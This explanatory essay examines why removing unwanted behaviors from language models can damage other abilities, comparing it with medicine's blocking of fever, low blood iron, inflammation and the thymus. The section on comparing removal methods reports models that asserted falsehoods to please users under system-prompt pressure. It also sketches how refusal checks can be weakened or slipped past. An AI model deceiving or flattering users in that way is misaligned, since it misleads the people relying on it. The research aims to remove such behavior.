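# Hidden functions and collateral damage when unlearning behaviors from trained models

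## What it means for an unwanted behavior to have a hidden function

An unwanted trait has a hidden function when it does something useful that nobody notices until the trait is gone. Fever is a familiar medical example. People take drugs to lower it, yet it appears to be an evolved defense against infection, and Best and Schwartz (2014) point out in *Fever* that no experimental data support the usual view of it as harmful. It is still unclear whether lowering a fever increases deaths. According to *Warming up for a better fever*, which describes a trial in children with cancer, the evidence from studies of critically ill patients with infections is too limited to tell.

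In a newer case, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's language model Llama 3 70B before and after safety training. Their paper, *Aligned but Blind*, reports that the training cut the model's agreement with explicit racial stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, but in word-association tasks the share of answers that linked "black" with guilt, weapons and other negative things rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. They argue that the trained model had become less likely to treat "black" and "white" as words about race, so nothing set off its safeguards against racial bias.

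Developers often find a behavior they want to remove from a finished model (the target behavior). Instead of rebuilding the model from scratch, they can train it further to lose the behavior, which researchers call unlearning. Sometimes an ability or a safety property gets worse at the same time. Any such unintended loss is collateral damage, but the right response depends on its cause. A better method helps if the first one was too blunt, but even a perfect method will cause the same damage if the rest of the model relied on what was removed.

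### How a language model gets its behaviors

A language model's behavior comes from training and isn't written by hand. The model is a large network of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called a parameter or weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

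Activations are the numbers that a model's neurons produce while it processes a text, and they change with every word. When a pattern of activations regularly stands for something, such as a place or a danger, researchers call it a representation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a representation of Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that representation and activated the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

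In pretraining, developers train a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns to predict how each text continues. The resulting base model has learned grammar and facts, along with any threats and prejudices in the text. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model's good outputs and penalize its bad ones, often based on human judgments. All these stages change the same network, so later training builds on what the network has already learned. No stage produces a list of what the model has learned or which parts depend on which.

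### Why an unwanted trait persists

A trait may persist because it helps. In animals, one hint of this is that the trait survives despite its drawbacks. Casadevall (2016) notes in *Thermal Restriction as an Antimicrobial Function of Fever* that a fever of 2°C can raise a mammal's metabolism by 20%, yet vertebrates, arthropods and segmented worms all show the response. In a model, training keeps whatever raises the training score, even if it isn't useful in other ways. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the example of long-winded answers in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The comparisons that developers use for preference training tend to favor longer responses, so models learn to pad their answers whether or not the padding helps users.

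Other traits are by-products of something that helps the model, and have no benefit of their own. For example, a model that learns to follow crime novels will probably also become able to write threats, because both use much of the same knowledge.

Some traits remain simply because training did not remove them. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) discusses earlier work on a form of preference training that shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. This training left the internal directions that promote toxic language largely in place, and small changes elsewhere steered the model's activity around them. The procedure required only suppression, meaning that the behavior becomes rare in the output, and the training achieved that.

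The presence of a trait in a trained model is weak evidence that it does anything valuable. Some traits are leftovers from training that no longer have a function, and removing one should do no harm if the method is accurate. Even a trait that training rewarded may have done nothing except raise the training score.

### Four causes of collateral damage

When developers remove a target behavior and something else gets worse, one possible cause is lost function, meaning that what got worse relied on the removed trait or on the representation behind it. Barez and colleagues describe how this might happen in computer security, where a model without a detailed understanding of software vulnerabilities might also fail to spot and avoid similar ones in new contexts. Their reasoning is clear, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result. If it is right, avoiding vulnerabilities would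 be a dependent property, one that works only while the unwanted knowledge is present, and it would be lost however carefully developers removed that knowledge.

Interference comes from shared parameters. Lindsey and colleagues explain that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is thought to be one reason a typical neuron takes part in several unrelated tasks. Changing the neuron to alter one task may therefore disrupt the others. The simplest unlearning method runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, and Barez and colleagues report that it also disrupts unrelated knowledge. When interference causes the damage, nothing else relied on the target, so a more precise method can avoid it.

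Spread by association occurs when correcting one behavior also changes others because the model has learned that the behaviors go together. Training a model not to flatter might make it curt in general if the people in its training text who never flatter also tend to be curt.

Unmasking differs from all of these because the removal exposes an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. For example, a model that refuses every question about chemistry looks safe on the subject of explosives, but it may never have learned to tell a dangerous question from a homework problem. This gap becomes visible once developers remove the excessive refusals. The bias study can partly be read this way, since Llama 3 already gave the negative association in 64.1% of cases before any safety training, while an unbiased model would score about 50%.

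### A made-up example

A hypothetical model decides whether to refuse a request by adding two internal signals. One, *v*, measures how violent the subject is, and the other, *r*, measures how much the user wants practical instructions. Both range from 0 to 1, and the model refuses when *v* + *r* exceeds 1.5. Users complain that the model's stories are too gory, so the developers find *v* and erase it.

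| Request | *v* | *r* | Sum before | Sum after erasing *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story with a sword fight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0, model answers | 0.1, model answers |
| Instructions for injuring a neighbor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8, model refuses | 0.9, model answers |
| A cake recipe | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9, model answers | 0.9, model answers |

The sword fights become bland, as the developers wanted. The refusal check is unchanged, but it now computes the same sum for the request about the neighbor as for the one about the cake, so the harmful request passes. The model would still do well on tests of its stories and general knowledge, and only a test with harmful requests would catch the problem.

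This case is an example of lost function. If the check had used only *r*, and the edit had weakened *r* because some neurons carried both signals, the cause would be interference. If the developers had trained the model on bland stories and it had then started to avoid wars in history lessons, the cause would be spread by association. And if the model had only ever refused requests because of gory wording, not because they were harmful, the removal would have unmasked a weakness that people could already exploit with politely worded requests.

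The developers could instead have left *v* alone and trained only the writing style, and the check would still fire. Suppressing a behavior is often considered worse than removing its basis, because a suppressed behavior can come back. But suppression may be safer when something else depends on that basis.

Real refusals seem to work somewhat like this. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning combines these into a more general "harmful request" signal that triggers refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a laboratory question that Google's small model Gemma 2 2B normally answered. Strengthening an internal "infectious disease" signal made the model refuse. But real checks are probably less fragile than the invented one. Lindsey and colleagues counted several dozen influential signals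 behind refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so losing one might leave enough others to trigger a refusal. However, their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Two tests that separate the causes

One test compares a crude removal method with a precise one when both suppress the target behavior equally. The other restores the behavior and checks whether the lost property returns. The expected results depend on which of the four causes applies.

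| Cause | With a more precise removal | With only the trait put back |
|---|---|---|
| Lost function | Damage stays | Property returns |
| Interference | Damage shrinks or disappears | Property stays lost |
| Spread by association | Damage can shrink, if the method teaches the model to keep the behaviors apart | Property may return with the trait |
| Unmasking | Weakness stays visible | Trait hides the weakness again |

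#### Comparing a crude and a precise method

Equal suppression matters because a method that removes less of the target behavior may do less damage for that reason alone. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides a comparison close to the ideal. The study used two open 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. Both gave the right answer in a neutral setting but often asserted falsehoods when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) pressured them to please the user. The cruder method trained the models to give exactly the same reasoning and answers under pressure as they had given without it. The more precise method, PACT, kept the honest answers but began the reasoning by acknowledging the pressure and deciding not to give in. PACT also trained on a retain set of legitimate system prompts,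 on which the model had to stay unchanged.

On QwQ, deception fell from 66.6% to 0.7% with the cruder method and to 1.0% with PACT. But of the 30 secrets that the prompts told it to keep, the original model kept 27, the version corrected with the cruder method kept only 2, and the PACT version kept 28. On R1, the figures were 28, 2 and 25. The cruder method had taught the models to ignore their instructions in general, and standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect this.

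The comparison suggests that keeping a secret and misleading a user are separate skills, and that a model can lose one without the other. But even the better method, PACT, caused one loss. It made the models less likely to agree with a user who suggested the *correct* answer, with agreement falling from 91.5% to 77.0% on QwQ and from 88.9% to 52.8% on R1. The drop was steepest on questions that the models could not answer unaided, where they could not tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Any method that stops blind deference will also stop it when the user happens to be right. Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy and not a loss, which is fair, but it also looks like a clear case of lost function, because deferring had sometimes led the models to the right answer.

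A single low score cannot support such conclusions. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about relearning, the return of unlearned knowledge when a model is trained further. Developers can train a model to resist relearning, but a model that has become bad at learning anything will also relearn little. In one of the paper's comparisons, two training variants had similarly low relearning, but one learned new tasks worse than the model did before the defense was added, and the other learned them better.

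The test has limits even when developers run it well. If the damage disappears, the cause could have been interference or spread by association, and the test cannot distinguish them. The precise method may also have rebuilt the property rather than spared it. PACT's retain set included secrets to keep, different from those in the evaluation, and without that set the method preserved secret-keeping in only 9 of 30 cases on QwQ. If the damage stays, the behavior may have had a function that was lost, or perhaps nobody has found a precise enough method yet. Methods with equal scores may also have removed different amounts of the behavior. Another method reduced QwQ's deception to 2.5%, but in 20 of 25 flagged answers that the researchers audited, the model still flattered the user and had dropped only the false claim.

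#### Putting the trait back

Researchers can restore a trait by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations while it runs, or by replacing some of the activations. Sun and colleagues replaced activations in the smaller Llama 3 8B with ones from a prompt that was plainly about race, and the bias in word associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports the lost-function reading, but the bias was still far above 50%, so either the missing awareness of race was only part of the cause or the replacement only partly restored it.

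Testing whether a trait had a hidden function requires restoring only that trait. Undoing the entire edit would repair every kind of damage, so it could not show whether the damage came from losing the trait or from the edit's other effects. Retraining the trait is easy, but it is a doubtful substitute because it can alter other things. In the PACT version of QwQ, ten training steps on deceptive examples raised the automatically counted share of deceptive answers from 2.9% to 59.3%.

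A positive result can be misleading because a strong artificial signal may trigger a safeguard that had failed for some other reason, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Lindsey and colleagues often had to push internal signals well beyond their natural strength to get interesting effects, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the removal may have damaged the parts of the model that used the trait.

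Restoring the behavior also cannot distinguish lost function from unmasking. If developers put the blanket refusals back into the chemistry model, it will look safe again whether or not it could ever recognize a dangerous question. To tell the two apart, developers have to test the original model with requests that get past the refusals. If it already gave dangerous answers to those requests, the weakness existed before developers removed the refusals.

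## Why evolution keeps unpleasant defenses, and when they can be blocked

Doctors face much the same problem, because a symptom that a patient wants gone may be part of the illness or part of the body's response to it. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the evolutionary biologist George Williams helped found Darwinian medicine, the study of why natural selection has left bodies vulnerable to disease. In *Evolution and the Origins of Disease* (1998), they distinguish the body's defects from its defenses and argue that people often mistake one for the other.

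### Defects and defenses

A defect is a flaw or a breakdown. In the human eye, for example, nerves and blood vessels run across the inside of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit. A defense, such as pain, fever, cough, vomiting or anxiety, is an unpleasant response that protects against a threat. Coughing defends against pneumonia by clearing the lungs, and people who can't clear them are likely to die of the disease. The rare people who cannot feel pain don't get uncomfortable when they stay in one position for too long, so their joints lose blood supply and deteriorate. They usually die by early adulthood.

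The usefulness of a defense doesn't make the disease itself useful. Nesse (2016), in *What is evolutionary medicine?*, calls it a common and serious mistake to look for benefits in pneumonia, epilepsy or cancer. He explains chronic pain and anxiety disorders as failures of the systems that control defenses. So a doctor who knows that pain is useful in general still doesn't know whether a particular patient's pain is helping.

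People easily mistake a defense for the disease. They notice many defenses only when illness or danger triggers them. These defenses feel bad, probably because the discomfort teaches people to avoid its cause. Drugs that block them bring relief, usually without serious harm. Nesse calls this mistake the "clinician's illusion" in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). He writes that most clinicians realize that a cough is useful, but fewer recognize fever as a defense, and many see little use in anxiety or sadness.

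### The smoke detector principle

Many people can block these protective responses without obvious harm. Nesse and Williams argue that this is because most of the time the defense was responding to nothing important, though some people do come to harm, as a few clinical trials have found. A smoke alarm that reliably wakes a family in any fire will also go off when the toast burns. Until there is a fire, taking out the battery will seem like a good decision, because it will mostly silence false alarms.

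Nesse derives this "smoke detector principle" from signal detection theory, the mathematics of acting on uncertain signals. Let *D* be the cost of the defense, *H* the cost of the harm if a real threat meets no defense, and *p* the probability that the threat is real. Assume for now that the defense works fully, so that no harm occurs when the body responds. Responding then costs *D* whether or not the threat is real. Not responding costs *H* if the threat is real and nothing otherwise, which is *pH* on average. Responding is cheaper when *D* < *pH*, or

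*p* > *D*/*H*.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 flights happen when there is no lion, but all 100 together use 10,000 calories, which equals the harm from the one attack they prevent.

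The 99% applies only to the faintest noises worth fleeing from. Louder ones are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. In his 2005 paper, Nesse calculated this share for signals that overlap with harmless noise. If half of all cues come from real danger and the danger does 10 times as much harm as the defense, a little over a third of responses are false alarms. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, half of them are. If it does 1,000 times as much harm and only 10% of cues come from real danger, the share rises to 89%. Making the signals much easier to tell from noise then lowers it only to 65%. Nesse could not find data on how well real defenses separate danger from noise, so these figures show what is possible and are not estimates for any actual symptom.

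Vomiting and panic are more or less all-or-nothing, but fever, pain and coughing vary in strength. For these, the best level is the one at which the burden of the defense plus the remaining harm from the threat is lowest. In one of Nesse's illustrations, a defense of strength *L* imposes a burden of 0.05*L* and leaves harm of 1/(*L* + 0.1). The total is lowest, at about 0.44, when *L* is about 4.4. A response three units too weak raises the total to about 0.75, while one three units too strong raises it only to about 0.50. Overshooting is therefore safer when the size of the threat is uncertain. This may be one reason that drugs can often weaken a defense without doing much harm. But some defenses become dangerous at high levels. A very high fever can cause seizures, for example, so too strong a response may then be worse than one that is too weak.

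### Blocking one alarm and blocking them all

We can also use the numbers from the lion example to see what happens if doctors always block a defense. Suppose 100 patients have the same defensive response and each has a 5% chance of facing a real threat, so on average five do. The defense again does 100 units of harm, an unmet threat does 10,000, and the defense works fully.

| | Cost if the defense runs | Cost if doctors block it |
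|---|---|---|
| 95 false alarms | 9,500 | 0 |
| 5 real threats | 500 | 50,000 |
| All 100 patients | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Blocking the defense prevents 10,000 units of harm but causes 50,000, a net increase of 40,000. Yet 95 of the 100 patients are better off by 100 units each, while the other five are worse off by 9,900 each. A doctor who tried this on 10 patients would have about a 60% chance of seeing no harm. Even if harm occurred, it might look like a bad case of the disease rather than an effect of the drug.

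Nesse therefore warns that even after many safe prescriptions, the next one may do harm. After surgery, for instance, a patient may need to cough to clear the lungs, and suppressing the cough too much can lead to pneumonia. He suggests that something similar may explain why many mice look normal after researchers disable one of their genes. The gene may matter only in a situation the mice haven't faced.

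When treating a single patient, a doctor may know more about the threat than the patient's reflexes can detect. Nesse and Dawkins (2010), in *Evolution*, a chapter in a medical textbook, give this as the reason that blocking a defense is usually safe. A doctor who knows that a vomiting patient has swallowed no toxin can safely stop the vomiting. But the doctor has to be quite sure. Suppose that an examination clears 80 of the 100 patients, but one of the 80 faces a real threat. Blocking the defense in all 80 prevents a total harm of 8,000 but causes a harm of 10,000, because the remaining risk is 1.25%, still above the 1% threshold. More generally, Nesse (2004) argues in *What's Your Law?* that blocking is worthwhile only if doctors can anticipate when the response is likely to be essential.

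These figures assume that the defense works fully, but real defenses often don't. If a defense prevents only part of the harm, that part replaces *H* in the formula. With a defense that prevents half the harm, the threshold rises to 2%, and blocking all 100 alarms causes 25,000 in harm instead of 50,000, which is still more than the 10,000 saved. If the defense prevents only a fifth, the harm equals the savings, and below that doctors should block it every time. Blocking can therefore be the right choice even when the threat is real, either because the defense prevents too little harm or because other defenses provide enough protection without it.

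The threshold that evolution set may also be wrong for a modern patient. When a failing heart moves too little blood, the kidneys retain fluid, which makes the condition worse. According to Nesse's 2005 paper, this response evolved for dehydration, by far the most likely cause of low blood pressure in the natural environment, and doctors prescribe diuretics to counteract it. Natural selection also favors reproduction rather than health or comfort, as Nesse and Dawkins note, so suffering adds to *D* in evolutionary terms only if it reduces the number of descendants. A patient may reasonably give a night of pain much more weight and accept a small risk to avoid it.

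### Objections to explaining symptoms as defenses

A clever person can invent a use for almost any trait. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticized biologists for dividing organisms into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each one. Some traits may be by-products, like spandrels, which are the spaces left over between arches.

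Nesse (2011), in *Ten questions for evolutionary studies of disease vulnerability*, gives an example of a weak evolutionary explanation. Acute glaucoma, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, can cause vomiting, and one hypothesis was that the vomiting evolved to lower the pressure by ridding the body of salt. Nesse finds this unlikely because a rare disorder of adult life could hardly have shaped such a specific response, and vomiting probably wouldn't relieve the pressure. The vomiting may be a side effect of more general mechanisms.

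The smoke detector principle can be abused in the same way. Anyone can explain away a response that looks excessive by supposing that *H* is very large, and there are few measurements to contradict them. The formula shows that a well-adjusted defense can produce many false alarms, but a symptom with many false alarms is not necessarily a defense.

The criticism continues within evolutionary medicine. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have been too quick to assume that tumor-suppressing genes evolved to suppress tumors. For example, the gene BRCA2, known for its role in breast cancer, has relatives in plants and fungi and also takes part in the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. They see cancer resistance as a by-product of selection for keeping the body's tissues in working order.

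They may well be right about the history, but people with a faulty BRCA gene still have a higher risk of cancer. The harm from removing a trait depends on what the trait does now, and a trait can be useful without having evolved for that use.

A trait can also persist without being useful. Nesse and Williams once suggested that people might still have an appendix because smaller, thinner ones are more prone to appendicitis, which would make it dangerous for evolution to shrink the organ gradually. Nesse doubts this explanation, but it shows how a trait's drawbacks could conceivably keep it in place. *Reframing the significance of menstruation* (Etxeberria and Rodriguez-Muguruza, 2025) describes a decades-long dispute over whether menstruation, which occurs in only about 1.6% of living placental mammal species, has a function or is a by-product of other reproductive traits.

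Some symptoms help the pathogen instead of the patient. Nesse and Williams describe the biologist Paul Ewald's proposal to sort the effects of infection by whether they benefit the host, the pathogen, both or neither. A runny nose might expel a virus, spread it to other people, or both. Where sewage gets into the water supply, the diarrhea of cholera patients spreads the bacteria even if the patients soon die. Blocking a symptom that benefits only the pathogen doesn't weaken the patient's defenses.

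Nesse accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that all adaptive explanations are illegitimate. He thinks researchers should test each one against every alternative. He also warns doctors not to replace the clinician's illusion with the belief that defenses are always useful, because they would then withhold relief from people whose suffering serves no purpose.

### Evidence that a trait is a defense

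The way the body controls a trait can be evidence that the trait is a defense. In a fever, the set point of the body's thermostat rises, which is stronger evidence of a defense than waste heat from a faster metabolism would be. Nesse and Williams describe infected lizards that moved to warmer places until their bodies were several degrees above their usual temperature. Lizards that could not do so were more likely to die. Elderly rats, which can no longer produce high fevers, also sought out warmth when researchers exposed them to infection. Animals would be unlikely to raise their temperature in such different ways if the higher temperature had no function.

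Researchers can also examine how well a trait's details fit its supposed job. In *Reverse Engineering the Febrile System*, Shepard, Bharwani and colleagues (2016) agree that fever is an adaptation but find earlier arguments for this inadequate. They point instead to the many helpful immune responses that fever activates. They argue that the effect of heat on chemical reactions does not fully explain these responses, and that natural selection seems to have modified several of them so that fever can coordinate them.

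Comparing individuals is easier but less reliable. In an experiment that Nesse and Williams describe, the biologist Lee Dugatkin sorted guppies by how they reacted to a predatory bass, then left each group in a tank with a bass. After 60 hours, 40% of the timid fish were alive, compared with 15% of the ordinary ones and none of the bold ones. This is good evidence that caution helps guppies, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

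The problem is worse for morning sickness. Margie Profet proposed that nausea protects the fetus by keeping the mother away from toxins, and found that women with more nausea had fewer miscarriages. But a healthy pregnancy might itself cause more nausea. Nesse and Williams call the evidence supportive but hardly conclusive, and suggest checking whether females of other species change their food preferences when pregnant. The theory also predicts more birth defects among the children of women who had little or no morning sickness.

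The most direct way to test whether a trait is protective is to block it with a drug and see who gets worse, but the drug may have effects of its own. Nesse and Williams point out that an antinausea drug blamed for birth defects could be associated with them even if it did not itself harm the fetus, because it stopped a protective nausea. A second drug that relieved nausea in a different way would help settle the question, since it should also raise the risk if the nausea was protective. Nesse wrote in 2005 that it would be simple to study what happens when doctors block common symptoms, but that for many such decisions nobody had yet done so.

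## What happened when medicine blocked or removed traits with hidden roles

Researchers have since run dozens of the fever trials that Nesse found missing. The evidence on other traits is less complete, but there are also large trials or cohort studies on low blood iron, inflammation, the thymus, pain, and the tonsils and appendix. Doctors had reasons to think each of these was useless or harmful in their patients, but each probably does something useful. Some patients were still better off without the trait. When patients were harmed, the cause was sometimes the method of removal rather than the loss of the trait.

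### Fever

Doctors usually treat a fever to relieve discomfort and reduce stress on the body, according to *Fever therapy in febrile adults* (Holgersson, Ceric and colleagues, 2022). They also treat fevers in heavily sedated patients in intensive care. A fever raises the body's demand for oxygen, and doctors hope that lowering the fever will protect tissues already short of oxygen.

The best-known evidence against suppressing fever is Matthew Kluger's 1975 work on infected desert iguanas. The iguanas could get a fever only by moving somewhere warm, so he could prevent it without a drug that might have effects of its own. Franco Cuadrado, Hyland Bruno and Schwartz (2013), in *Fever: Friend or Foe?*, write that all the iguanas that warmed themselves survived, while *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?* mentions only a significant increase in survival. Either way, the work is good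 evidence that fever protects untreated iguanas.

In 2014, Best and Schwartz cited studies suggesting that fever-reducing drugs increased deaths in critical care and in influenza. The HEAT trial, published as *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection* (2015), tested this in intensive care, where patients also get antibiotics and, if necessary, machines that support their failing organs. Researchers randomly assigned 700 patients with fever to receive either a placebo or a gram of acetaminophen (paracetamol) every six hours. After 90 days, 15.9% of the acetaminophen group and 16.6% of the placebo group had died. The two groups also spent about the same number of days alive and out of intensive care.

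Holgersson and colleagues pooled the results of 16 trials with 2,415 hospital patients. Among patients treated for fever, 23.0% died, compared with 22.6% of the others. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 10% fewer deaths to 19% more. At these death rates, that means from about two fewer deaths per 100 patients to about four more. The trials therefore rule out a large benefit but not a modest harm.

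Single trials can easily mislead. In one small trial in the pool, 7 of 44 patients died after aggressive fever treatment, compared with 1 of 38 without it. In a trial of physical cooling, 43 of 101 cooled patients died, compared with 48 of 99 others. Chance could explain both results. *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?* describes an observational study in which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, were more likely to die if they received fever drugs, but doctors may have given the drugs to the sickest patients.

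The trials also tested treating fever, which is different from eliminating it. In HEAT, acetaminophen lowered the average temperature by less than half a degree Celsius compared with placebo. *Let fever do its job* describes two trials that went further and cooled critically ill patients below normal body temperature, one in meningitis and one in septic shock. Both stopped early because more of the cooled patients were dying. This doesn't prove that fever would have saved them, since a low body temperature can itself be harmful.

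Because the evidence remains uncertain, *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* for 2024 make only a weak recommendation against treating fever in sepsis. The pooled trials behind it showed 43 more deaths per 1,000 treated patients, but the confidence interval ran from 48 fewer deaths to 174 more.

### Iron

During an infection, the body moves iron out of the blood and into storage, which slows the growth of bacteria. Low blood iron can therefore be a defense, but it can also mean that a child has too little iron, which causes anemia and may impair development. The World Health Organization used to recommend routine iron supplements for young children wherever anemia was common.

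Sunil Sazawal and colleagues tested daily iron supplements for young children on Pemba, an island in Zanzibar where malaria was common (*The Lancet*, 2006). They randomly assigned 24,076 children under three to iron and folic acid, the same supplements with zinc, or a placebo. The researchers stopped giving iron early on the advice of the trial's safety board. Children who received iron were 12% more likely to die or need hospital treatment for a serious illness (confidence interval 2% to 23%). Deaths alone were 15% higher, but this difference could have been due to chance.

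The average result did not hold for all the children. In a smaller part of the trial, researchers also tested the children's blood and looked for and treated malaria and other infections. In this group, children who were anemic and short of iron had fewer serious illnesses if they took the supplements. A companion trial by James Tielsch and colleagues gave the same supplements to children in southern Nepal, where malaria was rare, and found almost no effect on deaths.

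Ami Neuberger and colleagues reviewed 35 trials from malarial areas for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2016. Children given iron had 9% fewer cases of malaria where health services could prevent and treat the disease, but 16% more where such services were missing. The reviewers rated the evidence for both figures as low quality, but the pattern fits the Pemba results. The World Health Organization now says that programs in malarial areas should give iron only alongside measures to prevent, diagnose and treat malaria.

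The simplest explanation is that a shortage of iron had been limiting infections, and that nets and medicines can provide the same protection. If so, the harm on Pemba came from removing that protection. However, the supplements also contained folic acid, which can weaken some malaria drugs. The trial had no group that took iron alone, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from iron.

### Inflammation

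In septic shock, an infection causes a patient's blood pressure to collapse. By the late 1980s, many researchers blamed the body's own inflammation, particularly a signaling protein called tumor necrosis factor (TNF). Animals given TNF went into shock. In 1987, Kevin Tracey and colleagues reported that an antibody against TNF protected baboons from an otherwise lethal dose of bacteria.

Charles Fisher and colleagues then tried a protein that binds TNF in 141 patients with septic shock. They reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1996 that the protein did not save lives, and that more patients died at the higher doses.

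| Treatment | Patients | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 33 | 10 (30%) |
| Low dose | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Medium dose | 29 | 14 (48%) |
| High dose | 49 | 26 (53%) |

The same protein became a successful arthritis drug, etanercept. In rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system attacks the joints, so the inflammation does damage without fighting an infection. Larry Moreland and colleagues gave the protein or a placebo to 180 patients whose earlier drugs had failed. After three months, symptoms improved by at least a fifth in 75% of the patients on the highest dose and in 14% of those on placebo. This result makes it less likely that the protein is simply poisonous, although the arthritis patients received smaller doses.

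TNF still helps people with arthritis to contain dormant tuberculosis, which many people carry without knowing it. In 2001, Joseph Keane and colleagues described 70 cases of tuberculosis in patients who had taken infliximab, another drug that blocks TNF. Doctors still use these drugs, but they now test patients for dormant tuberculosis first and treat it if they find it, so most patients can do without this protection.

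Blocking TNF is not always harmful in sepsis. In a much larger trial that Edward Panacek and colleagues published in 2004, an antibody fragment against TNF slightly reduced deaths among 998 patients with signs of strong inflammation, from 47.6% to 43.6%. Fisher's result may be partly due to the particular protein or the doses, and his groups were small.

### The thymus

The thymus is an organ behind the breastbone where T cells, a type of immune cell, mature. It is most active early in life and gradually turns into fat. Doctors removed or shrank it in infants before anyone knew what it did. More recently, surgeons have removed it from adults because they thought adults no longer needed it.

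#### Irradiated infants

In the early twentieth century, many doctors believed that a large thymus could suffocate a baby. Others saw it as a sign of a constitution so weak that vaccination or chloroform might kill the child. Ferguson (2015), in *Ignored Disease or Diagnostic Dustbin?*, draws on Ann Dally's work to explain the mistake. Nobody knew how large a healthy thymus was, so doctors took their standard from autopsies of children who had died in hospital. The thymus shrinks when the body fights an infection, so these children had unusually small glands, and a healthy thymus looked dangerously large by comparison.

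To treat a supposed disease called status lymphaticus, surgeons removed children's thymus glands, and many of the children died. Other doctors shrank the gland with radiation. In 1931, a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council concluded that the disease did not exist, but British medical students continued to learn about it until the 1950s.

In Rochester, New York, doctors irradiated infants for this reason until 1957. Adams, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of coronary events 55 Years after Thymic irradiation*, describe a study that has followed 2,657 of them and 4,833 siblings who were not irradiated. In an earlier analysis of these families, Adams and others had counted 50 thyroid cancers in the irradiated group and 13 among the siblings. *Thyroid Carcinoma in Children and Adolescents* partly attributes a peak in childhood thyroid cancer around 1950 to treatments like this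 one. The radiation also reached the Rochester children's hearts, but by a median age of 57, the irradiated group had had no more heart attacks than their siblings after adjustment for other risks.

The thyroid cancers were a case of interference, because the thyroid lies close to the thymus and the radiation hit both.

It is less clear whether the children also suffered from losing part of the thymus. Children with no working thymus develop severe immune deficiency. But surgeons often remove the thymus when they operate on infants with heart defects, and *Survival and autoimmune risks post-thymectomy* (Tsirkin, Khateb and colleagues, 2025) describes two follow-up studies of such patients. Removal changed their immune cells, and in one study they had far fewer T cells that had not yet encountered an infection. Yet neither study found a significant increase in autoimmune disease, in which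 the immune system attacks the body, and the one that looked at infections found no increase in those either. The immune system seems able to compensate, at least in part.

#### Adults after thymus surgery

Heart surgeons sometimes remove an adult's thymus just because it is in the way. Kameron Kooshesh, David Scadden and others at Massachusetts General Hospital tested the assumption that this does no harm. They compared 1,146 adults who had lost the thymus with 1,146 adults of similar background who had chest surgery but kept theirs. According to the hospital's *Study Reveals Unexpected Importance of the Thymus in Adults* (2023), 8.1% of the first group died within five years, compared with 2.8% of the second. Cancer was twice as common in the first group, at 7.4% compared with 3.7%.

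The researchers also took blood from 22 patients without a thymus and 19 with one, on average 14 years after surgery. Those without a thymus had about a third as much of a DNA marker found in newly made T cells, so the adult thymus probably still has a function. Scadden called it "absolutely required for health", but the comparison of deaths cannot support this because the patients were not randomly assigned to their operations.

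People have their thymus removed for many reasons. *Perspective on thymectomy in adults* points out that about 100 of the patients had myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles, and that drugs for it can increase the risk of infection and cancer. Detterbeck and Kaminski (2024), in *Deep dive into the NEJM study suggesting health consequences after thymectomy*, question how the researchers chose and matched the control patients, and when the differences appeared. The control group looks unusually healthy. In a separate analysis of patients with longer follow-up, 9.0% of those without a thymus died, compared with 5.2% in the general population. That ratio of 1.7 is well below the 2.9 in the main comparison.

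Studies with other control groups have found no increase in deaths. Shelly, Ani and colleagues, in *Long‐Term Cancer and Mortality After Thymectomy*, matched 398 people whose thymus had been removed with 398 heart bypass or valve surgery patients. The thymectomy patients died at a somewhat lower rate over ten years, though the difference could be due to chance. Other cancers were about equally common in both groups. But people who need a bypass have heart disease, which could hide some harm from losing the thymus. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controversies and consensus on immune function and long-term health risks*, cite a Finnish comparison with hernia repair patients, who should be healthier. It also found no significant difference in survival.

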